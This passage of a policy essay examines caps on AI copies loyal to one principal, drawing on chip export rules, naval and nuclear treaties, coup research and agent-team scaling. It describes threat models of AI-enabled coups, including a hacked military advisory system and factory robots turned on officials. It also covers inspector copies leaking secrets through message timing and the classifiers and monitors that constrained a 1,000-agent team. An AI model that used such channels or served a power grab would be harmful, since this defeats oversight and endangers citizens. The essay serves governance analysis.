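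An older device, regular renewal by the legislature, looks more promising. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Permission to run a state's loyal copies could expire every few months unless parliament renewed it, with some votes from the opposition. The president would command the copies from day to day but could not keep them without parliament's consent. The expiry date would have to be built into the hardware, because copies need only electricity, whereas soldiers eventually go home if they aren't paid.

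Branches of one state can also trust a shared system more easily than hostile states can. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a country might accept AI enforcers for its own use because it has confidence in everyone who develops them. Parliament and the courts could each put engineers on the team, which a foreign rival could hardly expect to do.

But dividing control doesn't limit the total. If a hostile neighbour is building loyal copies, every branch may agree to build more.

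### Chip quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The closest any government has come to an international limit is a US rule on chips. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have limited how much AI computing power most countries could import. It was meant to keep advanced AI away from China and other adversaries, and to keep the largest training projects in the United States and allied countries. The rule was not aimed at loyal digital minds, but limiting a country's chips would also have limited how many loyal copies it could run.

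Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy as many chips as they liked. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect to be refused. All other countries, from Switzerland and India to Yemen, got a quota.

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of arithmetic speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that chips differ too much in size for their number to be a good measure. Most commentators translated the quotas into H100s, the Nvidia chip then standard in the industry. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, each country's quota was 49,901 H100s, worth roughly $1.25 billion, which had to last until the end of 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of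 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a government could double its quota by signing an agreement to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones.

| Recipient | Limit in H100-equivalents | Counts against the country's quota? |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 allied countries | None | No quota |
| Small orders elsewhere | About 1,700 per recipient per year | No |
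| Other licensed buyers in a quota country | 49,901 between them, or about 100,000 with an agreement | Yes |
| Trusted companies based in quota countries | 320,000 per company per country by the end of 2027 | No |
| Trusted companies based in the US or allied countries | Less than 7 per cent of the company's computing power in any one quota country | No |

A country could therefore hold far more chips than its quota. The White House expected most orders to be small, especially those from universities and medical institutions. But the exemption applied separately to each recipient and reset every January. Thirty unrelated recipients could have imported about 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the country's entire quota to the end of 2027.

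A company based in the United States or an allied country could apply for a trusted status that let it build data centres almost anywhere. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in those countries and less than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home. A company with two million H100 chips could have put 500,000 of them in quota countries, spread over at least four, with almost 140,000 in any one of them.

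Companies based in quota countries could apply for a national version of this status. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips held by either kind of company did not count against the country's quota. A single company with national approval could have held more than six times as many chips as the quota allowed everyone else.

These exemptions made sense for keeping chips out of China, since the trusted companies had to meet strict security standards. They would be a mistake in a cap on a state's loyal copies, because a government can seize a data centre on its own territory, however trustworthy the company that built it.

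The quotas did at least take chip performance into account. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s, and described this as a shrinking allowance, which is only half right. The smaller number of chips would have done the same amount of arithmetic, but each country's computing power would have shrunk relative to that of the exempt allies, who could keep buying. A quota country could have run more copies each year as software improved and still fallen further behind them.

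### What became of the quotas

The rule annoyed many of the countries it limited. The law firm Steptoe mentions Poland and Israel, two US allies that had to accept quotas while other allies did not. According to CSIS, Malaysia stood to lose the most because it was on course to have the world's third-largest data centre capacity by 2026. The software company Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have broken the 7 per cent rule. CSIS argued that even countries with little chance of leading in AI would resent a rule that stopped them from trying. It expected countries to pool their quotas, develop their own mid-range chips or turn to open models, many of them Chinese.

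CSIS also thought the Trump administration would probably keep and extend the rule. Instead, on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials objected that the rule burdened companies and harmed diplomatic relations by downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

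A year after the announcement, GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that officials had merely decided not to enforce it. GAO thought that this decision was also a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. A press release was therefore enough to end the quotas in practice, and the same could happen to any cap that relies on one department to enforce it.

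In late February 2026, the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft replacement. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that it would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world. The conditions got stricter with the size of the order:

- Up to 1,000 GB300s would get accelerated approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Operators of medium-sized installations would have to disclose what they were doing and allow American inspectors on site.
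- Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their governments, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters.
- For 200,000 or more, the draft considered requiring the buyer's country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

A rich enough country could have kept buying under the draft, so it worked more as a price than as a cap. The department withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason. A former official told Freifeld that the administration was probably divided over how to combine AI supremacy with national security.

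BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a new rule with no country quotas. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for chips going to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (roughly 760 H100s' worth) to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy.

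The new rule is a better model for counting than the quotas were, because it counts computing power by user, traces each user to its ultimate parent company, and adds together data centres that share work. A cap on a state's copies would need all three features.

No exporter ever had to comply with the quotas, so we can't tell whether they would have worked. But the episode shows that a state with a near-monopoly on an essential input can set limits for everyone else and still find them too burdensome to keep. The quotas also didn't limit the United States itself, and other countries would probably notice that if Washington proposed a cap on loyal copies.

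### Tonnage and warheads

States have sometimes accepted numerical limits on themselves. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain each agreed to keep no more than 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships. Japan accepted 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Tonnage served much the same purpose as TPP. A navy could choose between many small ships and fewer large ones, although no battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

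The exemptions soon shaped what navies built. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit their total tonnage, so the powers competed to build cruisers at or near that limit. Aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count, and Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to qualify for this exemption. A second treaty, in 1930, closed both gaps. Many Japanese officers resented their country's lower ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the first treaty, which ended in 1936.

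New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Inspectors could visit a missile base and count the warheads on a chosen missile, which were covered to hide their design. But each bomber counted as one warhead, even though an American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Bombers don't normally have nuclear weapons on board in peacetime, so the negotiators chose a figure that was easy to check instead of one based on how many weapons a bomber could carry.

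A treaty on loyal copies might make a similar compromise by assigning a fixed number of copies to each type of chip. If it assumed ten copies per H100, a state with 50,000 of them would count as having 500,000 copies, even if most were idle. Inspectors would only have to count chips, although negotiators would have to revise the figure as software improved. Counting the copies running during a visit would be more accurate, but the count would be nearly useless a day later. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, which is reasonable for missiles that take months to build, but a state with spare hardware could start a million copies overnight.

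New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The United States and Russia had already used the single extension the treaty allowed, so it expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement ready. The treaty had a workable way of counting warheads, but that wasn't enough to keep it in force once relations collapsed.

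### A rival that does not limit itself

Even if digital minds could be counted perfectly, a state might refuse to limit them for fear of a rival that had no limit. Shulman makes this argument about brain emulations that willingly accept deletion. He thinks they would be much more productive than emulations that want to survive. He also cites economic models in which an economy of emulations doubles every few weeks. A country that banned emulations willing to be deleted could then fall behind very quickly. Its government might drop the ban, or the less regulated country might spread its own values, by force if necessary.

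If two economies start out equal and a limit on copies makes one grow a fifth more slowly, how quickly it falls behind depends on the overall speed of growth. At present-day rates, say 3 per cent a year against 2.4, the faster economy would take about 120 years to become twice as large as the other. If one doubled every four weeks and the other every five, the faster one would be twice as large after 20 weeks and eight times as large after 60.

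Shulman adds a military reason. If a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population, people who care about their own survival would be horrified. A population of self-sacrificing copies might accept those losses, because it could replace them by running new copies on captured hardware. Bostrom and Shulman think a race to grow is more likely than an immediate attack with heavy losses, but they expect coercion to become easy and attractive once one side is far ahead.

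This is a strong argument against banning useful copies in one country alone, but it is weaker against a cap on copies loyal to a particular ruler, because the productivity gains Shulman describes don't depend on whom the copies serve. Some come from copying workers at their best and deleting them when they tire. He thinks a country could gain even more by testing different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies and building the next generation from the best performers. It could do both with copies loyal to their employers or to the law, and would lose only any extra work a ruler gets from personal devotion. The very short doubling times are also theoretical, and at ordinary growth rates a government would have decades to notice that it was falling behind.

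A country with too few armed copies could lose a war before its economic growth made any difference. Copies loyal to a constitution might fight as well as copies loyal to a president, so a state could restrict presidential loyalty without disarming. But a neighbour would see the same number of armed copies either way, and might well build more of its own.

### Joint monitoring teams

Shulman thinks that only some form of global governance could prevent this competition, and that self-sacrificing copies could help to create it. Suppose two hostile states, A and B, agree to run no more than a million loyal copies each. In Shulman's scheme, an inspection of B's computers would work roughly like this:

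1. Each state supplies copies that it trusts. They work as a team inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering.
2. All the members see the same information from B's computers and buildings.
3. Each member has its own way to alert the outside world, so B's copies can't silence A's.
4. Every message is short and public, which makes it hard for A's copies to send home B's secrets in code.
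5. The program regularly returns the team to a saved state, and the copies forget what they have seen.

B would have reason to admit A's inspectors because they could report a violation but take home almost nothing else.

Inspectors can still leak secrets through the timing of their short public messages. An inspector that can choose the second at which it sends its hourly "no violation" can convey one of 3,600 prearranged messages, so the program would have to fix the time. A team that forgets each visit also can't notice patterns, such as a data centre that always goes offline the day before an inspection. A sealed log that only later teams could read would help. No team can inspect a data centre it doesn't know about, which is why Shulman imagines monitoring teams that observe and test everyone in the world.

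Monitoring on that scale could be worse than the arms race. A system that can test every citizen for treaty violations can also find every dissident, and two dictators might agree to use it for that purpose. The scheme also needs loyal copies as inspectors, so it could limit each side to a million copies but could not eliminate them unless the inspectors were exempt.

Detecting a violation only helps if somebody responds. If state B secretly doubled its forces every four weeks and state A took 20 weeks to agree on sanctions, B's forces would be 32 times as large by the time A acted. The treaty would have to specify the response in advance and set the limit low enough for A to survive the first few weeks of a violation.

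### Treaty bots

Instead of a mixed team, A and B could use one of Bostrom and Shulman's treaty bots, which would serve the treaty rather than either state. Bostrom and Shulman think such a bot could enforce agreements that rely on judgement and are hard to write as ordinary contracts. A bot that understood the purpose of the 1922 naval treaty might have counted the *Ryūjō*. It could also decide whether copies that a ministry described as loyal to the constitution really answered to the president.

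The difficulty is getting both states to trust it. Bostrom and Shulman describe two methods:

- **Joint construction.** Both states build the bot together and make it transparent enough for each to understand. This fails if either state can't detect a subtle flaw or hidden instruction that the other has inserted.
- **The weaker state builds and the stronger state checks.** This is the same arrangement as for the licence inspector. It fails if the weaker state can't build a good enough bot, and for many treaties the bot would need at least human-level general intelligence.

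If one state is far ahead in AI, the other may be unable to do either, even though that is when it most needs a treaty. It would have a better chance while the two were still close, or with help from a third country that both trusted.

A treaty bot also needs some way to enforce its decisions. If it can only report violations, the states have to respond themselves. It could control the off-switches on both sides' chips, or command an armed force larger than either state's, but a hidden flaw would give whoever knew about it control over both countries. Even an honest bot might enforce a bad treaty for ever, since exact copying would preserve its commitment. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early, so the bot should probably have an expiry date. The two states would have to negotiate again whenever it expired. Bostrom and Shulman are less confident that AI can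 help states reach agreements than that it can enforce them.

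## Where a threshold could be set

A court, a licensing authority or a treaty bot can enforce a cap only after somebody has chosen the number. A regulator could set the cap below the smallest force that could seize an institution, or above the size of the largest legitimate project. It could also base the cap on how many copies one human can supervise. Depending on the method and on the work the copies do, the cap could be 20, or it could be more than 1,000.

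### The smallest force that could seize power

A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, and they can be a tiny part of an army. In South Korea in 1961, about 3,500 soldiers seized Seoul for Park Chung-hee, out of armed forces of roughly 600,000. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, explains that soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most of them wait to see which side will win, then join it. The plotters' main task is to look as if they have already won. Generals are better placed to do this than sergeants, and coups led from the top of the armed forces succeed about two thirds of the time, compared with less than a third for those from the lowest ranks.

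To turn this into a cap, let F be the smallest human force that could carry out a coup, r the number of soldiers that one armed copy can replace, and k the number of principals who might act together. Each principal's armed copies should then number fewer than:

n = F / (r × k)

Suppose three battalions of 500 soldiers are enough, so F is 1,500. If a copy can replace three soldiers and five principals might conspire, n is 100. If one battalion is enough and a copy can replace five soldiers, n falls to 20, still with five conspiring principals. Under more optimistic assumptions, where three battalions are needed, a copy can replace only one soldier and only three principals might conspire, n rises to 500.

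All these inputs are guesses, and r is the hardest to estimate. Copies can work around the clock, but that gives them little advantage in a coup that lasts one night, when human soldiers can stay awake too. The regulator should choose a number near the bottom of the range, because a cap that is too high could allow a coup to succeed, which is much worse than forcing some people to hire human guards.

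If Singh is right, the robots in the rest of the army matter as much as the plotters' own. Robots built to obey the constitution wouldn't change sides even if a coup looked likely to succeed, so plotters would need a larger force to beat them. F would be smaller if the robots were instead built to obey whoever appeared to be in command.

Holding a country takes far more force than seizing its capital. James Quinlivan, a mathematician at RAND, pointed out in 1995 that ordinary policing in the United States took two or three officers per 1,000 people, while Britain had needed about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya and Northern Ireland. At the higher rate, a country of 10 million would need a force of 200,000. If each copy of a digital mind worked five times a human's hours, about 40,000 copies could do the same work.

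A cap of 10,000 copies would prevent a ruler from holding a rebellious country with them alone, but it would be far too high to prevent a coup, and a ruler who had already seized power could repeal it. The cap therefore has to be based on the force needed to seize power.

### Why the ceiling should depend on the work

A limit of 20 would make no sense for a company's purchasing agents, since 20 more of them would not help anyone stage a coup. This is the main reason to set separate limits for different kinds of work, close to zero in armies and police forces and much higher elsewhere.

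A near-zero ceiling would cover only robots loyal to a particular person, so it would not disarm the state. The state would carry out a leader's orders somewhat more slowly, which is partly the ceiling's purpose.

Some unarmed jobs also need a very low ceiling. Forethought is especially concerned about loyal AI systems in institutions that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. A dozen loyal copies could falsify a national result if they held the jobs of the dozen officials who compile and certify it. Military communications need a low ceiling too. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A handful of officials hack the system so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and is already over, and they take the key buildings with hardly any opposition. Singh describes the same trick,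 which doesn't depend on the number of armed copies.

Forethought also suggests, more speculatively, a rule that fully autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens. They could operate abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and AI systems, but only the human army could respond to an insurrection by humans. This would set a ceiling of zero for one task, so enforcing it wouldn't require counting anything. But the rule wouldn't stop robots from surrounding a parliament without firing, and a ruler might evade it by describing protesters as foreign agents.

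Ceilings set by function fail if a principal can quickly change what the copies do. Forethought imagines a company whose general-purpose robots run its factories. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones and kills or disables the officials who could stop him. The robots would all have been classed as industrial workers. To apply Forethought's rule for convertible robots, a regulator could count a copy as armed if its principal could arm it within a few days.

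### The largest legitimate project

A threshold based on need would start from the biggest job that society would want somebody to do with AI agents. Several projects in 2026 give an idea of how big that job might be.

A small example is a project described in Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare*, in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the project, said it used several agents because a single session can do only one thing at a time and separate agents can specialise.

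Projects in mathematics have been larger. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A researcher and dozens of agents produced it in 11 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed "swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors.

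The DNA data search that Bassi reported used about 950 agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the largest team, in which 1,000 agents proved Fermat's theorem again in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them.

| Project | Agents | Cap of 50 | Cap of 100 | Cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 16 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | Dozens | Unclear | Probably passes | Passes |
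| Finite simple groups | Dozens, perhaps in several swarms | Unclear | Unclear | Probably passes |
| DNA search | About 950 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, November | 1,000 | Fails | Fails | Passes, with none to spare |

A regulator couldn't tell from the word "dozens" whether a project complied with a cap of 50, since it could mean 30 agents or 90. Only the cap of 1,000 looks high enough for all five projects, and even that would have stopped Anthropic from adding one more helper in November. A regulator who had allowed three times as many agents as the compiler project used would have set the cap at about 50, and the DNA search used 19 times that number.

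The two Fermat projects raise a more basic doubt about setting a threshold by need. If "dozens" means about 50, the number of agents rose twentyfold between September and November, yet the larger team wrote only a third as much text. The smaller team used about 13,000 agent-hours and the larger one 28,700. The comparison is imperfect because the November team had a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof. But it suggests that the theorem didn't need any particular number of agents, and that the number used depended on how soon somebody wanted the proof and how well they had organised the work. A cap on working time, one part of effective labour, would fit such projects better than a cap on copies.

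A regulator also cannot count on technical problems to keep teams small. According to Martin, more than half of the company's 100-agent runs on a single shared machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The engineers then gave each agent its own small virtual machine and set up a shared database where agents could claim tasks and leave notes. This let them run ten times as many agents.

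However, none of these projects needed loyal copies. The program that checks a proof gives the same result whoever the agents serve, so the mathematicians would have gained nothing from agents willing to break the law for them. If the test by conflict separates loyal copies from ordinary ones well enough, the cap would not apply to any project in the table.

The threshold then depends on who has a legitimate need for personal loyalty, and how many copies they need. The roles most likely to require it are bodyguard, confidential secretary and negotiator. The newspaper owner who applied for a licence wanted 40 copies. A family with ten houses and four guard posts at each could cover them with 60 robots, if six can share the shifts at each house. Another 40 copies for private correspondence and security would bring the total to 100. It is hard to think of a private person who needs many more.

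This still conflicts with the limit of 20 armed copies. The family would have to employ people at some of the houses, and those people could refuse an order to march on the capital. If the test can't identify loyal copies reliably, the regulator would have to cap all agents, and any cap high enough for research would also be high enough for a private army.

### How many copies one person can supervise

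Management researchers use the term *span of control* for the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the term to AI and calls it crucial to find out how many agents a human expert can oversee reliably, without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The paper doesn't give a number, because it depends on the goal, the field, how serious a mistake would be, and how capable the agents and overseers are.

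Older estimates of how many people one manager can supervise are low. In 1933 the consultant V. A. Graicunas counted the relationships a manager must track, including those between subordinates and those with every possible group of them. For n subordinates his formula gives n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1), which is 100 for five people and 222 for six. He concluded that five was usually enough. The formula probably overstates the difficulty of supervising copies of one template, because a supervisor who understands one copy understands a lot about the rest.

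Research on robots offers a more useful formula. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called the number of robots one person can control *fan-out*, and a common version is:

fan-out = (time a robot can work alone + time it then needs from a person) / time it then needs from a person

One person can handle ten robots if each works alone for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, or 97 if each can work alone for eight hours. But a software copy running at 50 times human speed finishes eight hours of work in less than ten minutes, so the same person can't keep up with even three.

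In a US military exercise in 2021, one person supervised a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots. Julie Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University estimated that the operator was overloaded only about 3 per cent of the time. They measured workload, so the result doesn't show whether the operator would notice that one robot was following somebody else's orders.

Where to set a threshold depends largely on whether a machine can check the results. In September, agents working on Fermat's theorem proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days, or about 2,700 a day. No researcher could have read them all, but none needed to, because a proof-checking program verified every step. In November, automated controls also restrained what the agents did. Each agent worked in a sealed environment without internet access, a classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, and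 another monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

Tomašev and colleagues call this property verifiability, and say tasks that are hard to verify need trusted workers or expensive oversight. They also want stricter controls on irreversible actions. An arrest is hard to verify and a shooting can't be undone, so an armed copy may need a supervisor almost to itself, while one person could leave a thousand proof-writing agents running overnight.

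It also matters who the supervisor is. If the president personally supervises 20 loyal guards well, they will do exactly what the president wants, which makes them more dangerous. Supervision is a safeguard only if the supervisor is someone other than the president and can refuse the president's orders.

This suggests a different rule, which would require a principal to have one independent human supervisor, with the power to stop the copies, for every s copies. A principal with 10,000 copies would need 1,000 supervisors if s were 10, but only ten if s were 1,000. If s is small enough, the rule restores some of the dependence on other people that loyal copies remove. The number of copies allowed would also rise and fall with the principal's human support, so a popular leader could have more copies than a hated one.

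The supervisors would have to be human. In the November experiment one lead agent directed 999 helpers, so a principal allowed to use AI supervisors would need almost no people. Even human supervisors may stop paying attention. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that people carry out without much thought once they accept somebody's authority. A supervisor who approves 200 harmless requests a day will probably approve a harmful one too. The principal would also try to pick obedient supervisors, so another body should appoint them, at least for armed copies.

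### A single line or a sliding scale

The simplest cap is a single limit, such as 1,000 copies per principal. It is easy to understand, and a regulator can check it without asking what the copies do, although some firms would probably stay just under it. But no single number would prevent a private army and still leave room for useful work. A limit of 20 would prevent the army but stop a great deal of useful work, while a limit of 1,000 would allow both. This problem will probably get worse, because better software will let fewer copies carry out a coup while legitimate projects keep getting bigger.

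A sliding scale changes the limit with the size of the principal. Rome had one in the Lex Fufia Caninia of 2 BC, which restricted how many slaves an owner could free by will. Freed slaves usually became citizens, and they often owed services to their former owner's family. The historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus, who lived in Rome at the time, complained that some owners freed all their slaves to get a grateful crowd at the funeral. The jurist Gaius recorded the scale:

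| Slaves owned | Share the owner could free by will | Most that this allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | All | 2 |
| 3 to 10 | Half | 5 |
| 11 to 30 | A third | 10 |
| 31 to 100 | A quarter | 25 |
| 101 to 500 | A fifth | 100 |
| More than 500 | No share set | 100 |

Read literally, the scale let an owner of ten slaves free five but an owner of twelve only four. To correct this, the law let every owner free at least as many as the largest owner in the bracket below could. Any stepped scale needs a similar correction.

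A modern version could count human employees instead of slaves owned, and loyal copies instead of slaves freed. A firm with ten employees could then have five loyal copies, and a firm with 500 could have 100. A firm with 100,000 could also have only 100, so the largest principals would remain the most dependent on people. But this scale would reward firms for splitting up. Fifty firms with ten employees each could have 250 copies between them, so the aggregation rule would matter even more than under a single threshold.

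Roman owners could get round the law by freeing slaves while they were alive, since it covered only wills. It also freed slaves in the order the will named them, so some owners wrote the names in a circle so that nobody could tell who came first. When they did, none of the slaves went free. The owner was dead by then, so the slaves bore the whole penalty, much as copies would if a regulator deleted them for their principal's offence. The law lasted more than five centuries, until Justinian repealed it.

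### Tiers, and Lord Bergavenny's fine

English law restricted retainers, the men who wore a lord's badge and fought for him if necessary, according to their function. From 1390 a series of laws limited who could keep them. A statute of 1468 banned lords from retaining anyone except household servants, officials and legal advisers, whose numbers it did not limit. The penalty was £5 per man per month.

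In 1507 a court fined George Neville, Lord Bergavenny, £5 a month for each of the 471 men he had kept illegally in Kent for 30 months. The indictment listed 25 gentlemen, 440 yeomen, four clergymen, a cobbler and a tinker. The fine came to £70,650, far more than he could pay, and Henry VII settled for £5,000 in instalments.

A fine per copy per day would have the same advantage, since it would grow with the size of an illegal force and the time the principal kept it. The exemption for servants is more troubling, because a lord could call a fighter a footman, just as a principal could call an armed robot a porter. The law also limited lords but not the king. An act of 1504 let Henry license retainers, so he could allow his allies to keep the men he denied to others. He had no large standing army, so he needed some lords to have followers. A modern head of state with an army of loyal copies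 would have no such reason to let anyone else keep theirs.

Tiers combine this approach with the numbers worked out above. The following ceilings are only an illustration and don't come from any published proposal:

| Work | Ceiling on copies loyal to one person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces, police, electoral commissions | None allowed | Danger |
| Armed private guards | 20 | Danger |
| Other public offices | 100, with an independent human supervisor for every 10 | Oversight |
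| Unarmed private work | 100, or up to 1,000 after a public hearing | Need |

Each person would also need an overall limit, so that nobody could fill every tier at once. The hearing for larger numbers is based on Forethought's suggestion that AI research projects using a lot of computing power could need approval from more people and closer review.

The weak point of tiers is assigning copies to them, because software can change jobs in seconds. A thousand copies that answered letters in the morning could be flying drones by the afternoon if their principal had a thousand drones. For the armed tiers, inspectors should therefore count drones, robots and weapons as well as copies, because a principal can't duplicate the hardware overnight.

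## What a cap would cost in productivity

A cap of 20 or 100 loyal copies reduces productivity only if the principal wants more than that. The loss then depends on how much the extra copies would have produced and on who does their work instead.

### Shulman's case for uniform copies, and Hanson's reply

Shulman expects emulations willing to be deleted to produce more, partly because their owner could copy them at their best and delete the copies when they tire. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on any job that takes less than about an hour. For a longer job, the owner could let an emulation learn the background, save it in that state, and use copies of it for the rest.

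That gain comes only once, but gains from experiments would build up. An owner could test different kinds of training on large numbers of copies, or alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so this research depends on the owner being free to delete those copies.

Shulman's remaining reason concerns piracy. Whoever pays for the experiments cannot earn the money back if the improved emulation copies itself until wages fall to the cost of hardware. Patents might help, but labour would be such a large share of business costs that firms would be enormously tempted to steal a good worker. Copies that share their owner's aims would refrain from multiplying even if no court enforced the limit.

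The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, that property rights, contracts and trade could cheaply secure most of these gains. An emulation could agree before it starts that it will receive certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer cover its costs. This would select to some extent for minds that accept such terms, but they wouldn't need to be devoted to a larger group. Owners would need property rights anyway to stop other people's emulations from stealing from them, and extending those rights to copies of the same mind would cost little more.

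Hanson also thinks uniformity lowers productivity. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one central mind, what each learns on its own job is lost, because there may be no way to merge a thousand separately adapted minds into one. The mind that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist in that task. Letting copies specialise would solve this, but their values might then drift apart, and finding and correcting the drift could take a lot of resources. He points out that in both species and human organisations, small groups share values much more closely than large ones.

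A recent experiment supports the point about uniformity but also suggests a simple remedy. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running the same model had to decide separately whether to use a shared resource, and a group could complete at most eight jobs. Groups running a model called Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The agents requested the resource almost equally often in both cases, so the improvement came from agents in the same group making different choices. A model called Haiku made the same choice every time, whatever numbers it received.

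Hanson is more convincing on how far shared values will spread, because Shulman doesn't explain how copies could specialise and stay identical. But Hanson concedes that it will be efficient to train one emulation intensely and fill a whole range of jobs with its copies. A cap on how many loyal copies each principal may have need not interfere with this. A maker could train one excellent accountant and supply copies to a thousand principals, making each copy loyal to its buyer at the end of training.

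Piracy is the only one of Shulman's reasons that depends on copies being loyal to their owner. A copy is less worth stealing if it will refuse to work for the thief. This protection looks weak for AI systems, since a thief who has the model's files can try to retrain it.

### A simple model of the loss

Suppose the output of a project is N^λ, where N is the number of copies working on it. If λ is 1, doubling the number of copies doubles the output. If λ is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many copies. If λ is 0, extra copies add nothing.

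Take an indivisible project, meaning one that a single principal has to run as a whole, with 1,000,000 copies and a λ of 0.5. Its output is the square root of a million, or 1,000. A cap of 100,000 copies reduces this to about 316, a fall of 68 per cent. In general, if the cap leaves a fraction r of the copies, the project loses 1 − r^λ of its output. For a project with a fixed amount of work to do, the loss takes the form of delay:

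| λ | Output lost if the cap halves the team | Output lost if it leaves a tenth | Time needed with a tenth of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 37% | 1.6 times as long |
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% | 3.2 times as long |
| 0.8 | 43% | 84% | 6.3 times as long |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 10 times as long |

Now suppose the million copies work on ten separate projects, with 100,000 on each. The principal keeps one project, and nine other principals take over the rest along with the 900,000 surplus copies. Every project has the same number of copies as before, so productivity doesn't fall, whatever the value of λ. In practice the other principals would take over the hardware and start their own copies, since few people would want 100,000 workers loyal to a competitor.

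If nobody takes over the other nine projects, the principal does best by spreading the 100,000 permitted copies over all ten, and total output falls by 68 per cent, the same as for the indivisible project. If new principals take over seven of the nine, the first principal can use the 100,000 copies on the remaining three, and total output falls by about 13 per cent. How much output a cap removes therefore depends heavily on whether other people have the money, hardware and unused allowance to carry on the work.

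Breaking up a single large project can raise total output. With λ at 0.5, ten teams of 100,000 produce 316 each, or 3,162 together, compared with 1,000 for one team of a million. The gain is real if the teams are looking for ten different drugs, but not if they are all proving the same theorem. If λ were above 1, so that each added copy made the others more productive, breaking up a project would reduce total output even if every copy found a new principal.

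### How much another copy adds

Nobody has measured λ for teams of a million. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising a team, across 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements. Each arrangement had the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than one agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent.

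Mistakes also spread more easily in teams whose members worked independently, where errors grew 17.2 times by Kim and colleagues' measure, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work. Teams generally did worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time, although that threshold comes from 2025 models and may have changed.

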